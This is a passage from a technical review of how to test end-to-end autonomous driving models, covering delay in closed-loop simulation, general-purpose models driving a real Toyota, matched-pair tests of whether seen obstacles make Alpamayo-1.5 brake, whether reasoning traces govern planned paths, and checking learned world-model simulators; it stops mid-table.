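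2. The model then plans again from synthetic images. The researchers rendered these before the test, from positions around the place where the human driver ended up. The positions extend up to two metres to each side and include points further ahead and further back.
3. The scores from this second stage count for more if the position is close to where the model's own first plan ended. The weight is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance and σ² is 0.1. A position 10 centimetres away counts about twice as much as one 40 centimetres away, and one a metre away counts for almost nothing.
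4. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by the weighted average of the second-stage scores.

Across 83 planners, this score had a correlation of 0.89 with results from ordinary closed-loop simulation, against 0.83 for the one-stage version. It therefore accounts for about 80% of the variation in those results instead of 70%. It needs an average of 13 planner runs per scene, which can all happen at once, while closed-loop simulation needs 80. It also gives low scores to models that copy their recent motion. On the public leaderboard in March 2026, a network that received only the car's own motion scored 14.1, while the best model using sensor data scored 54.5.

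In a test of whether models fail the second stage because the synthetic images look odd, one planner scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on synthetic images from the same positions. When the viewpoint was moved, its score fell to 44.2, although it recognised roads and vehicles about as well as before. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from being off the usual path.

Applying the correlation to foundation models that drive from camera images is an extrapolation. The closed-loop simulator in the comparison doesn't produce such images, so the 83 planners received the true positions of all the vehicles and a detailed map instead. The researchers also discarded starting positions in which the car had already hit something or left the road, so the test covers recovery from a drift but not from a serious mistake. They do not claim that the score predicts driving on real roads.

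### When collisions and progress disagree

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) arranges these tests by how much the model's actions affect what happens next. Bench2Drive and AlpaSim are both fully closed-loop. AlpaSim uses neural rendering to produce photorealistic sensor data instead of game graphics, and researchers have used it to test Alpamayo and Qwen-Drive-1.0. A closed-loop run in any simulator produces separate figures for collisions, leaving the lane or road, and progress, and a model that is better than another on one measure may be worse on a different one.

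*Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from the CARLA simulator, which advances in steps of 50 milliseconds. LMDrive, an older driving model built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, is too slow to compute a command at every step, so it computes one at every second step and repeats it in between. The researchers attached a small, fast network that can issue a new command at every step, and tested it on 32 routes at both rates.

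| | LMDrive, every second step | With fast network, every second step | With fast network, every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route completed | 37.0% | 82.1% | 94.0% |
| Infraction score (1 = no infractions) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Driving score | 28.8 | 34.0 | 32.9 |
| Departures from the route per km | 25.0 | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| Collisions with vehicles per km | 3.2 | – | 11.2 |
| Driving outside the lane per km | 7.9 | – | 1.1 |

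The system in the middle column has the highest driving score, but its lead over the one in the last column is within the variation between runs. The system in the last column is by far the best at making progress and keeping its lane, but its rate of collisions with vehicles is more than three times the original's. The rate is per kilometre, so longer drives alone don't explain the increase. Part of the reason may be that the original system often got lost or stuck before it reached the traffic. The paper concludes that the new system completes routes through traffic "it has not learned to negotiate safely".

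A team that watched only the driving score would have seen it rise from 28.8 to 32.9 and called this an improvement. For a release decision, each measure needs its own limit. (All three versions are hopeless as real drivers, of course. At 11.2 collisions per kilometre, the car hits another vehicle about every 90 metres.)

### What delay costs on the road

At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 16 metres to stop, plus the distance it travels before the brakes take effect. The last column of this table assumes that a stationary car comes into view 20 metres ahead.

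| Delay | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance | Result with a stationary car 20 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 17.5 m | Stops 2.5 m short |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 23.0 m | Hits it at about 22 km/h |
| 1 s | 13.9 m | 30.0 m | Hits it at about 39 km/h |

A driving model's response to an obstacle can be delayed by more than its computing time. If the obstacle appears just after the camera has taken an image, it won't be in the model's input until the next decision begins. If the model takes half a second per decision and starts each one only after finishing the last, it can take almost a second to respond.

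Bench2Drive's standard protocol hides the effect of slow decisions because the CARLA simulator pauses until the model makes each one. In SWIFT's comparison, UniDrive-WM has a driving score of 79.31 and takes about 2.5 seconds per decision, while SWIFT scores 80.30 and takes 0.11 seconds. The scores are nearly equal, but at 50 km/h a car driven by UniDrive-WM would travel about 35 metres before it reacted.

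Wang and colleagues then ran SWIFT without the pause. Each decision used the images available when it started, and its command took effect after a fixed delay. Until then, CARLA kept running with the old steering, throttle and brake settings. They ran all 220 routes three times at each delay.

| Delay | Decisions per second | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms (standard protocol) | 10 | 80.3 | 56.4% |
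| 100 ms | 10 | 75.6 | 52.1% |
| 500 ms | 2 | 50.2 | 16.7% |
| 1,000 ms | 1 | 11.3 | 0.9% |

The car makes ten decisions per second in both of the first two rows, so the 4.7-point drop between them is the effect of a tenth of a second of delay alone. At longer delays the car also makes fewer decisions, because each decision starts only when the previous command takes effect. The result at 1,000 milliseconds, where the car succeeded on 6 of 660 runs, therefore reflects decisions that are both later and less frequent.

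The test is also harsher on slow systems than it needs to be. SWIFT plans its path four seconds at a time, but the simulated car held its last steering angle during the delay. A car that kept following its planned path while it waited would probably do better at the longer delays. It still couldn't respond to anything that happened after the last image used for the plan, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

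### General-purpose models in a real Toyota

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) let general-purpose models drive a real car, with no pause for them to decide what to do next. The car, a 2022 Toyota Corolla, was fitted with a small computer from comma.ai that gave the models camera images and control of the steering and speed. The models ran in ordinary agent software on a laptop and could ask for new images, set a steering angle and speed for between 5 and 60 seconds, or stop. The car kept executing the current command while the model worked on the next one, and it braked when a command ran out.

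The course was a 127-metre corridor of cones in a parking lot, with one left turn, two right turns and some gentle bends. Speeds ranged from 0.5 to 3.5 m/s. A driver sat with a foot over the brake and ended the attempt if the car left the course or was about to hit something. Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous conversation and reflected on its mistakes after each failure. Progress is the share of the course the car reached while staying within four metres of the centre line.

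| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | – | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 s |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 s |

Response time here is the time from the model's previous tool call to its next motion command. By the time the car accepted a command from GPT-6 Astra, it had typically travelled about four metres since the last image the model had seen. That is tolerable at walking pace, but at 50 km/h a car covers 68 metres in 4.9 seconds.

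A slow model can avoid acting on old images by letting the car stop while it generates its next command, as Claude Fable 5.1 often did. But this Toyota's steering wheel took a median of 4.0 seconds to complete 90% of a steering change from rest, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was rolling. GPT-6 Astra sometimes kept the car moving by replacing a command while it was still running, which Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6 never managed. After its second attempt, Grok 4.6 planned to overlap its commands, but it then sent every one too late.

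Eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first turn, where the models misidentified which side of a diagonal line of cones the lane was on. Delay had little to do with these failures. GPT-5.6 Sol treated the cones' colour as marking the side and drove over the line. The two failed attempts that got furthest ended in planning errors. GPT-6 Astra sped up before it had finished lining up for a right turn, and Claude Fable 5.1 steered too gently into the same turn, using an image that was 20 seconds old. The car's minimum turning radius of about 16 metres also contributed.

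DrivingBench shows that an unmodified general-purpose model can complete a simple drive in a real car. GPT-6 Astra reached the finish zone after 4 minutes and 44 seconds, on a course that the researchers think a person would finish in well under a minute. The benchmark doesn't show how reliably the model would succeed, because each model had only one independent trial. Attempts within a trial share a memory, and the successful one came after the model had seen half the course. With one success in one trial, the usual 95% interval for the true success rate extends down to 2.5%.

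Even the ranking of partial results depends on details of the test. Under a rule requiring the car to stay within three metres of the centre line, GPT-6 Astra's first attempt would have scored 17% instead of 49%. The prompt also gave about 60 seconds as the time for a right-angle turn at full steering and 1 m/s, but the measured turning radius implies about 25. When GPT-5.6 Sol set the speed to 1 m/s in its third attempt, the car briefly reached 2.8 m/s. Some apparent driving errors may therefore come from wrong information in the prompt or imprecise controls.

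### Making a slow model fast enough

A popular solution is to split the system into a large, slow model that interprets the scene and a small, fast one that steers. In SWIFT, a video world model with 2 billion parameters processes the camera history once per second. A network with 0.3 billion parameters plans a path ten times per second, using the latest images and the large model's most recent output. The drawback is that the large model's information about the scene is 1.0 to 1.9 seconds old in the Bench2Drive test.

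The fast part handles urgent events well as long as it has current images. When the researchers withheld these from it, the driving score fell by 10.8 points, and success in emergency-braking scenarios fell from 88% to 62%. The car would take at least a second to respond to hazards that only the large model can interpret, such as a police officer's hand signals. An average score wouldn't show this weakness because such scenes are rare. SWIFT also needs two data-centre chips, and the car has to stand still briefly at the start while the large model builds up its history.

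Li and colleagues use the same split in their fast version of LMDrive, and their timings show how easily a test can make a system look better than it is. The model takes 32 milliseconds, which fits within the simulator's 50-millisecond steps, but the complete cycle, including sensor data handling and the test software, takes 58 milliseconds. The car still received a new command at every step because the simulator, CARLA, waited for each one.

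Distillation speeds up the whole system and avoids stale context. However, the student model loses some of the teacher's ability, and the loss may be concentrated in rare situations that barely affect average error. The student therefore needs its own closed-loop test with many unusual scenes.

Developers can also make the same model generate its output faster. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for NVIDIA's model in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*. By default, the model writes a separate reasoning trace for each candidate path, so the time grows with the number of candidates. The researchers had it write a single trace and generate all the paths from that. They also reserved memory in advance and recorded the sequence of instructions for the graphics chip, so the computer no longer had to issue them one by one. Together, these changes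 cut the delay by up to 69%, with little effect on the quality or variety of the paths.

When the candidates share a trace, one misreading of the scene can affect all of them, and they differ only because the path generator starts each one from different random noise. It is a little worrying that sharing the trace changed their variety so little. The separate traces may have been mostly the same, or the trace may have little influence on the path. If it has little influence, it is poor evidence of why the car does what it does.

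The path generator can sometimes use fewer refinement steps without lowering the driving score. SWIFT scored 90.7 on NAVSIM with one step, 90.6 with two and 90.4 with five. This result may not carry over to other models, such as Alpamayo, which uses ten steps.

### A test protocol

A closed-loop test that takes delay seriously could work as follows.

1. **Test the release version on the target hardware.** Testers run the exact configuration they plan to release on the car's own computer, alongside all the other software it will run. Jeon and colleagues used a desktop machine, the NVIDIA DGX Spark, and found that preparing the input alone took about 250 milliseconds. NVIDIA's figure for the entire process in Alpamayo-R1 is 99. A delay measured on one computer says little about another.

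2. **Measure the whole delay, including the worst cases.** The clock starts when the camera captures the image and stops when the brakes or steering respond. Testers report the median, the slowest one in a thousand and the longest delay, and note what was happening at the time. A car that makes ten decisions per second meets a one-in-a-thousand delay every 100 seconds on average. The SWIFT researchers timed 200 decisions, which is enough for a good average but can't reveal delays that rare. Long reasoning traces deserve special attention, because a complicated scene may produce more text just when the car has the least time.

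3. **Never pause the world.** The simulated traffic keeps moving while the model computes, and the old command or path stays in force until the new one arrives. If the simulator itself can't keep up with real time, testers can advance its clock by the delay they measured on the car's computer. They should use the full range of measured delays, with the long ones in the kinds of scene that caused them.

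4. **Vary delay and decision rate separately.** One set of runs keeps ten decisions per second and raises the delay, and another keeps the delay fixed and lowers the rate. This would show whether the car needs a faster model or just more frequent updates, which the SWIFT test can't distinguish above 100 milliseconds.

5. **Start some runs from bad positions.** The car begins half a metre off centre, slightly too fast, or at an angle to the lane. Some runs should start with a wheel already over the edge of the road, since pseudo-simulation leaves such cases out.

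6. **Set a separate limit for each measure.** Collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress each get their own pass criterion, per kilometre and per scenario, and a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. Testers repeat every scenario with different random seeds and keep the individual failures, because a single collision in 200 runs disappears in an average but may be the most useful thing the test found.

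## Testing whether a seen hazard changes what the car does

When a car hits a stationary vehicle, the fix depends on whether the model detected the vehicle. A model that missed it may need better cameras or more training images, but better perception won't help much if the model detected the vehicle and still planned a path through it.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, separate three possible causes of an unsafe plan:

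- The model has no usable internal representation of the hazard.
- The model represents the hazard, but its path generator can't produce a safe response.
- The model represents the hazard and can respond safely, but the hazard has too little effect on the plan. The researchers call this a perception–action binding gap.

They found such a gap in Alpamayo-1.5, the NVIDIA model that writes a reasoning trace before it generates a path. The model often named the obstacle in its trace and then planned a path into it. (One of the researchers works at NVIDIA.)

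### The matched-pair test

Ordinary drives can't show how much a hazard affects the car's plan, because the road and the car's speed vary along with the hazard. In a matched pair, only the hazard differs.

1. Testers put a stationary obstacle in the lane of a moving car in a simulator, and record the camera images and the car's recent motion.
2. They delete the obstacle and render the same moment again, with the same road, light and recent motion.
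3. The model plans several paths for each version, because one path could be a fluke.
4. Testers compare the two sets of paths. Any systematic difference comes from the obstacle.

Let o₁ and o₀ be the images with and without the obstacle, and e the car's recent motion. The effect of the hazard is Δ(e) = D(q(o₁, e), q(o₀, e)), where q is the distribution of planned paths and D measures how far apart two distributions are. Cercola and colleagues used simpler stand-ins for D. One is reach, the distance the car would travel before it stops or the plan ends. Another is footprint intrusion, whether the area the car would sweep overlaps the obstacle. Testers need footprint intrusion because a plan can change a lot and still end in a crash.

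The same method works for any other input. Testers can vary the speed history or the reasoning trace while holding everything else fixed, and see which changes the car's path most.

### Alpamayo-1.5 and the stationary obstacle

Cercola and colleagues built matched pairs in the CARLA simulator with six kinds of obstacle, 8 to 30 metres ahead. The planned paths entered the obstacle's footprint 58.1% of the time at the first six sites and 65.0% of the time at six new sites with a different layout and appearance.

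To test whether the model had registered the obstacle, researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal image data. The probe scored 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one scene with an obstacle and one without, it ranks them correctly 99.8% of the time. Yet in every scene with the obstacle at 8 to 12 metres, planned paths ran into it. Most of the paths at 8 metres did brake almost to a stop, so the obstacle had some effect on the plan, but the braking came too late to avoid a collision.

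A probe shows that the information can be extracted from the model, but doesn't prove that the model uses it. At 8 metres, some of these crashes were unavoidable. The closed-loop tests are stronger evidence against the model because the car had room to stop.

In one test, researchers placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in 24 real scenes reconstructed in AlpaSim. The share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five. Stopping would have taken a deceleration of only 0.35 to 1.4 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. The collision rate without the added vehicle was already rather high, but even among the 18 scenes that the model had driven cleanly, it crashed in 13 once the vehicle was there.

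An inserted vehicle might look odd to the model, so the researchers also ran a test with a car that was already in the scene. In the control run, this car drove on as it had in the recording. In the matched run, it stopped at a place it had occupied in the recording. In 24 scenes, the ego vehicle had to brake to avoid the stopped car. It slowed by about 2 m/s compared with the control run but still hit the car in 13 of these scenes. It never touched the car in the control runs.

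### What the plan followed instead

Cercola and colleagues took 120 recorded clips and removed or replaced one input at a time to see which inputs controlled the plan. Removing the car's recent motion changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras. On another 120 clips with unusual events such as roadworks, the ratio was about 12. Swapping the reasoning trace for another had the smallest effect. The cameras mattered much more for steering.

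Even a perfectly safe model could show a large ratio on clips where nothing requires braking. A car's position in six seconds depends heavily on its current speed, so a model that isn't given the speed should produce a very different plan. The 12-to-1 ratio therefore explains the crashes only in combination with the matched pairs, in which the plan kept the car close to its current speed even when an obstacle made this dangerous.

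The researchers also tested whether a stronger warning in the trace leads to a shorter path. They put a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead and turned it from facing along the lane to sitting across it. The share of traces that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned reach increased slightly, by 0.41 metres, when it should have decreased.

This result is striking but a little fragile, because turning the vehicle also changes the images. The researchers therefore treat it only as supporting evidence. If the 8 metres are measured to the vehicle's centre, turning a normal car sideways also moves its nearest face about a metre further away. Many of the plans already braked nearly to a stop at that distance, so their reach could not shrink much further. The swapped traces are cleaner evidence because the images stayed the same.

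### Why recorded drives hid the fault

Alpamayo-1.5 appeared to perform well on recorded drives. Cercola and colleagues collected 273 moments in which the car was moving at 4 m/s or more with a stationary object 8 to 45 metres ahead in its corridor. Only 2.5% of the planned paths entered the object's footprint. However, most of these objects were cars parked at the kerb, and none of the scenes required the car to brake.

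Moments that require the car to react to a hazard are very rare in recordings, because human drivers slow down long before the situation becomes urgent. The nuScenes dataset contains only a handful of frames in which a car is still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed. A model can therefore fail to react in almost all of these moments and still have an excellent average score.

In the same 273 moments, the planned reach correlated with the car's speed (rank correlation 0.65) but not with the distance to the object (0.01). This fits the researchers' diagnosis but adds little support for it, because a careful human driver would also pass a parked car without slowing in proportion to its distance.

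### Guiding the path generator towards a stop

The remaining possibility was that Alpamayo's path generator simply couldn't produce a safe stop. The researchers tested this by giving it a direct push. The generator refines the path in small steps, and they changed each step to

x′ = x + Δt · v − η · ∇E(x)

Here x is the unfinished path, v is the direction the network outputs, and E is a penalty for driving too far forward. ∇E points towards a higher penalty, so subtracting it pulls the path back, and η sets how strongly. The model's weights don't change.

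The penalty applies to any part of the path beyond a stopping point. The distance to that point is the distance to the obstacle's centre minus half the obstacle's length, the length of the car ahead of its reference point, and a safety buffer. For example, with illustrative values of 20 metres to the centre, 2 for the half-length, 4 for the car and 1 for the buffer, the car should stop after 13 metres. The guidance depends on an accurate distance estimate. If the system overestimates the distance by 3 metres, the stopping point moves to 16 metres, which uses up the buffer and puts the car 2 metres into the obstacle.

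The researchers first supplied the exact position from the simulator, then replaced it with estimates read from the model's internal image data. The table shows the share of paths that entered the obstacle's footprint.

| Source of the obstacle's position | First six sites | Six new sites |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 58.1% | 65.0% |
| Averaged image data, wide camera | 13.4% | 28.6% |
| Averaged image data, wide and telephoto cameras | 16.1% | 18.5% |
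| Image data with its spatial layout kept, wide camera | 16.3% | 11.7% |
| Exact position | 14.5% | 6.0% |

With the exact position, every remaining intrusion at the first six sites came from obstacles 8 metres away, where a long vehicle leaves no room to stop. Guidance also worked in closed loop, where collisions in the 24 scenes that required braking fell from 13 to zero and the median gap to the stopped car was 18 metres. The path generator can therefore stop the car, so the fault is that the obstacle influences it too little.

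This fix is far from ready for use in a product. In the closed-loop test, the researchers supplied the exact position and kept the guidance on all the time, so the car never had to decide whether there was anything to brake for. The car also stopped 18 metres early, which is very cautious. The versions that use the model's own image data do have to decide whether to brake, and the one with the 13.4% result shortened the plans on empty roads by 4.6 metres, which is unnecessary braking. The other versions did not shorten those plans, but the new sites included only 12 empty scenes.

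The trigger also failed when the researchers moved it from CARLA's images to AlpaSim's. After retraining on the new images, it detected vehicles again but distinguished a vehicle from an empty road better than a stopped vehicle from a moving one, so a car with this trigger might brake for ordinary traffic ahead. External checks on the plan, which come later, need accurate distances to avoid the same problem.

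Other driving models have related problems. Senna, which chooses a manoeuvre in words, decided to slow down or stop in 12% of cases both with and without a hazard, although it often described the stopped vehicle. VaVAM, which drives from video and gets no separate speed input, had far fewer intrusions than Alpamayo-1.5 on recorded scenes, but in closed loop it collided just as often and left the road in most runs. Feeding it the same frame repeatedly reduced its intrusions to zero because it then planned paths too short to reach anything, so a low intrusion count alone does not show that a model drives safely.

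### Does the reasoning trace govern the path?

Several groups have directly tested the link between text and action, and they agree that good driving scores are almost no help in judging it. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 driving examples with written reasoning, and trained versions of the same model with different inputs removed. In closed loop, among vehicles that replayed their recorded movements, the full model scored 92.4 out of 100 and a version with neither images nor reasoning scored 92.5. Without the text inputs that gave its speed, history and route, the model's score fell to 79.2 in closed loop and from 92.6 to 54.6 in open loop.

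They also replaced the decision in the full model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the score barely changed (92.2). When they mirrored the car's recent sideways motion, the plan turned the wrong way in every sample they inspected, while the written reasoning stayed correct. These results partly reflect a weakness in the benchmark. A model can pass it without seeing the scene, so training to score well on it does little to make a model use visual input or reasoning.

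Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning traces of four finished models and measured how far the path moved. Any change of wording can move a path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. They used the effect of blanking the cameras as a yardstick, and the percentages below are their reported average path changes divided by that effect.

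| Model | Text deleted | Decision taken from another scene | Decision rewritten to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 4% | 10% |
| ORION | 7% | 1% | −1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 2% | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 14% | 19% |

AutoVLA and ORION react more to the presence of text than to its content, though ORION's figures come from a different set of recorded drives. Alpamayo-1.5 reacts more to the content. A wrong decision in its trace moves the path by up to a fifth as much as blanking the cameras does. Deleting the trace has no more effect than rewording it, so the model can plan much the same path without one.

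*VLADriveBench*, a set of tests from Uber, strengthens the case for Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers replaced the model's trace at every step on an empty road in CARLA. To check that replacing the trace had no effect of its own, they first put the model's own trace back in and got exactly the same path. A false report of a car ahead shortened the planned movement over two seconds by 0.39 metres on average, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. In closed loop, the false report left the car 20 metres behind after about six seconds. The effect may build up because each small slowdown enters the speed history that guides the next plan.

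In *VLADriveBench*, ORION responded to its text, but not because of what the text meant. One of its own traces made it slow down, and the same words in random order slowed it by almost the same amount. Repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect.

These results are compatible with the small effect that Cercola and colleagues found when they swapped traces. A swapped trace from an ordinary clip may imply much the same driving as the original, whereas the Uber team wrote its traces to require braking. CARLA's images also differ from the real ones Alpamayo learned from, so the model probably interprets them less well and relies more on the text. The Uber team therefore treats its effect sizes as upper limits.

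The results for the stationary car are harder to reconcile. In *VLADriveBench*, the unmodified Alpamayo-1.5 stopped for it in all four runs of a single scenario, with no other traffic, a top speed of 8.5 m/s and about 60 metres to approach. The obstacles in the tests of Cercola and colleagues were at most 40 metres away. More warning may explain the better result in *VLADriveBench*, but nobody has varied the distance and speed across both setups to find out.

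When a model's driving closely follows its reasoning text, errors in the text can also cause driving errors. When the Uber team put a pedestrian near the kerb and kept telling Alpamayo-1.5 that the road was clear, it hit the pedestrian in all four runs. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it did so in three out of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane, apparently because the car was so conspicuous. However, if a model's driving doesn't follow its reasoning text, the text can't explain what the car does.

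### Stated directions, causal questions and passenger instructions

Tests that check whether the trace and the path agree, without editing anything, give less clear results. Manalu and colleagues took scenes where the trace announced a move to the left or right and checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, while Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance.

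AutoVLA's text agrees best with its path, although the content of the text has little effect on the path. This is likely because the model receives a driving instruction as input, so the text and the path can both follow the instruction without one causing the other. Alpamayo's poor result may be somewhat unfair, because many of its traces describe a small nudge around an obstacle. On a bend, the road's curve can easily shift the end of the path more than the nudge does.

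When the trace named an object as a reason for the manoeuvre, the same researchers edited that object out of the camera images. The new traces consistently dropped the missing object, which is encouraging because it means the text depends on the images. But the new path didn't always follow the new text.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) asked 13 models 7,285 questions about which things in a scene affect the car and what would happen if they changed. For example, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb doesn't affect the car now but would after one step into the road. The best model, Cosmos-Reason-2, is a general model for physical scenes. It answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. The paper treats it as the base model for Alpamayo-1.5, which got only 36.9%. A score below chance suggests that the format of Alpamayo-1.5's answers was part of the problem, since the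 researchers counted any answer they couldn't parse as wrong.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and path error was −0.1. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate link is still possible. Chembu and colleagues also found that replacing Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning left its path unchanged, but they tested this on only one scene. The larger experiments by Uber and by Manalu and colleagues are stronger evidence.

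*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests driving models with requests from a passenger. The researchers start the car twice from the same situation with two different safe requests, such as turning left and going straight. A model passes the pair only if both runs succeed, so one that always turns left gets half of the runs right but fails the pair. Across six driving models in CARLA, 93.2% of the successful runs belonged to pairs in which the other run failed. In reconstructed real scenes, Alpamayo-1.5 had a perfect safety score and 97 out of 100 for driving, but it completed none of the 30 pairs.

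Obeying a passenger is a different skill from acting on one's own reasoning, and You and colleagues used the models as released, without training them for these requests. Their work still shows why a matched pair is useful, because the car might have done the same thing anyway in any single success.

### The developers' case for reasoning

NVIDIA argues that reasoning makes a model drive better in rare situations, makes its decisions easier to understand, and provides text that other systems can check. The driving experiments in *Alpamayo-R1* test the first claim. A version trained to write reasoning traces had 12% less path error on difficult recorded cases than one trained only on paths. In 75 difficult closed-loop scenarios, it left the road in 11% instead of 17%, and had close encounters with other road users in 3% instead of 4%.

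The off-road result is promising, but the two versions differ in close encounters by less than one scenario out of 75, and their overall safety scores were practically the same (0.87 and 0.86) when NVIDIA left out encounters that weren't the car's fault. These comparisons also can't show that the written text itself helps during the drive. Learning to explain decisions may have improved the model's internal representations, and that benefit could remain without the text. Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's trace hardly moves its path, which fits this explanation quite well.

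NVIDIA knew that the model's explanations may not match its driving, and it tried to train the two together. When it rewarded a small version of the model only for good reasoning, the reasoning grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but consistency between the explanation and the path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. When NVIDIA also rewarded consistency, it rose to 0.85.

This is an improvement, but the 0.85 is weaker evidence than it looks because NVIDIA measured consistency with the same rules it used as the reward. The rules translate the path into simple actions, such as slowing down or steering left, and compare these with the text. A path that brakes too late could therefore count as consistent with "slow down for the stopped car". The measure also can't show whether the text caused the action. In *VLADriveBench*, ORION had the best agreement between text and action, but it performed just as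 well with the words in random order.

There is better evidence that NVIDIA's training strengthened the link. Version 1.5, which had more training of this kind, responded three to five times as strongly to edited traces as Alpamayo-R1 did. But it is also the model that crashed into the stopped car in 13 of 24 scenes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) argues that agreement between reasoning and action is necessary but not sufficient, and that testers have to check every step from observation to action.

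### What a validator can infer from a sensible explanation

If a test car's model writes that the car should stop for a lorry in its lane, that is decent evidence that information about the lorry reached the part of the model that writes text. It isn't proof, because models also mention objects that aren't there. In scenes with a pedestrian in the lane, the two Alpamayo models mentioned other objects that weren't there in 17% to 21% of their traces, and ORION did so in 50% to 72%. The validator can remove the lorry from the scene and check whether the text still mentions it.

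To conclude that the car will stop, the validator needs matched pairs at every speed and distance in the declared domain where stopping is possible. The validator also needs to vary the speed history separately. If the lorry stays at 25 metres while the approach speed goes from 5 to 10 m/s, a sound plan still ends in front of it. If the planned stopping point moves through the lorry as the speed rises, the model has the fault that Cercola and colleagues found.

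Even if the car does stop, its explanation may not give the real reason. The car might have stopped because it was already slowing down, in which case it could fail to stop for the next lorry. An accident investigator can't settle this by reading the trace, because the trace only records what the model wrote. To find out what caused the car's behaviour, the investigator would have to rerun the scene with the text or the lorry changed.

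An explanation that omits something doesn't prove that the model failed to detect it, either. Explanations from both Alpamayo models mentioned a stopped car in the next lane less often as the distance to it shrank and it became irrelevant.

Traces can still be useful as a warning signal. Cercola and colleagues used them to help decide when the car should brake on one set of test scenes. A simple image-based detector caught 71% of the cases that needed braking. Adding the traces raised this to 87%, but also raised the false alarm rate from 11% to 18%. With a better detector, the traces caught only another 0.9% of cases and raised the false alarm rate by 16.7 percentage points. A trace that contradicts the planned path is also worth flagging for engineers, because at least one of the two is probably wrong.

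Further training changed how strongly the text affects Alpamayo's path, so a developer who retrains a model needs to run the matched pairs again, even if the new explanations read exactly like the old ones.

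## Checking a learned simulator before trusting its results

Alpamayo-1.5 hit stationary vehicles in simulators, so those results are only as reliable as the simulators. Passing results depend on the simulator too. If a stopped lorry fades out of the generated video as the car approaches, a driving model that never brakes will pass the test.

### Two unverified networks instead of one

Engineers can check a classical simulator piece by piece because they wrote its equations of motion. For example, they can make the simulated car brake at 4 m/s² from 50 km/h and see whether it stops in 24 metres. The simulator will always differ somewhat from reality, but they can measure the difference on a test track and report it. Then they use the simulator to test a driving model they don't yet trust.

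*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a generative world model has no equations to inspect, because it learned its behaviour from video, and no recording to compare its output with, because it generates futures that never happened. Testers then have two unverified networks, one that drives and one that simulates the road, and either could be responsible for a crash or a clean run.

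The problem is milder for simulators such as AlpaSim that reconstruct a recorded scene, because engineers can compare the rendered images with the originals. Some developers combine the two approaches. The simulator in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reconstructs the scene in 3D, then passes the result to a video generator, which fills in whatever the cameras didn't see. Checking the reconstruction does little to validate the parts the generator added.

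### What careful drivers don't teach

A world model's predictions are only reliable for combinations of observation and action that appear often in the driving recordings it learned from. Oefinger and colleagues call the other combinations the action-coverage gap.

Human drivers approaching a stopped vehicle almost always brake or steer away, so a simulator trained on human driving has hardly any examples of what happens when the driver does neither.

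The few examples that exist can be misleading. People sometimes accelerate towards a stationary car because the light has just turned green and the car is about to move off. A model trained on such moments could learn that accelerating makes the car ahead move. This resembles the causal confusion that leaves some driving models stuck at green lights. A simulator with this error would move the stationary car out of the way of any car that failed to brake.

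*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) found that world models trained only on expert driving generate outcomes that are consistently safe but inaccurate. For example, when commanded to follow a path that left the road, an earlier model called Vista didn't follow it.

To fix this, they collected 88,000 short clips in the CARLA simulator, where crashes do no real damage. Some clips came from a competent driver and some from a car that picked its steering angle and speed at random. They combined these with 4 million clips of real driving from the web and 85,000 real clips with precise action labels.

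The researchers then measured how far the path in the generated video was from the commanded one, on Waymo recordings that were new to the model. Vista scored 1.89, ReSim without the CARLA clips 1.18, and the full ReSim 0.86. Even real video scores 0.58 on this measure, so the CARLA clips removed about half of ReSim's error above that level.

But those commands came from human drivers. For dangerous commands there was no real video to compare with, so people compared the output of several models instead. ReSim got the most votes for both realism and following the path. People can easily see whether a car leaves the road as commanded, but it's harder to judge whether it should have skidded first. ReSim learned such behavior largely from CARLA and may reproduce CARLA's mistakes.

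Xiaomi's team also added rare events from game engines, video generators and public footage such as crash clips. These make up about 78,000 training samples, or 0.6% of the total, and the team left them out of the last stage of training. The model may well retain what it learned from them, but testers should check the finished model rather than rely on a list of its training data.

### Five levels of evidence

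Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for a learned simulator. Developers must show that the simulator meets each level before claiming the next.

| Level | What testers may conclude | Evidence needed |
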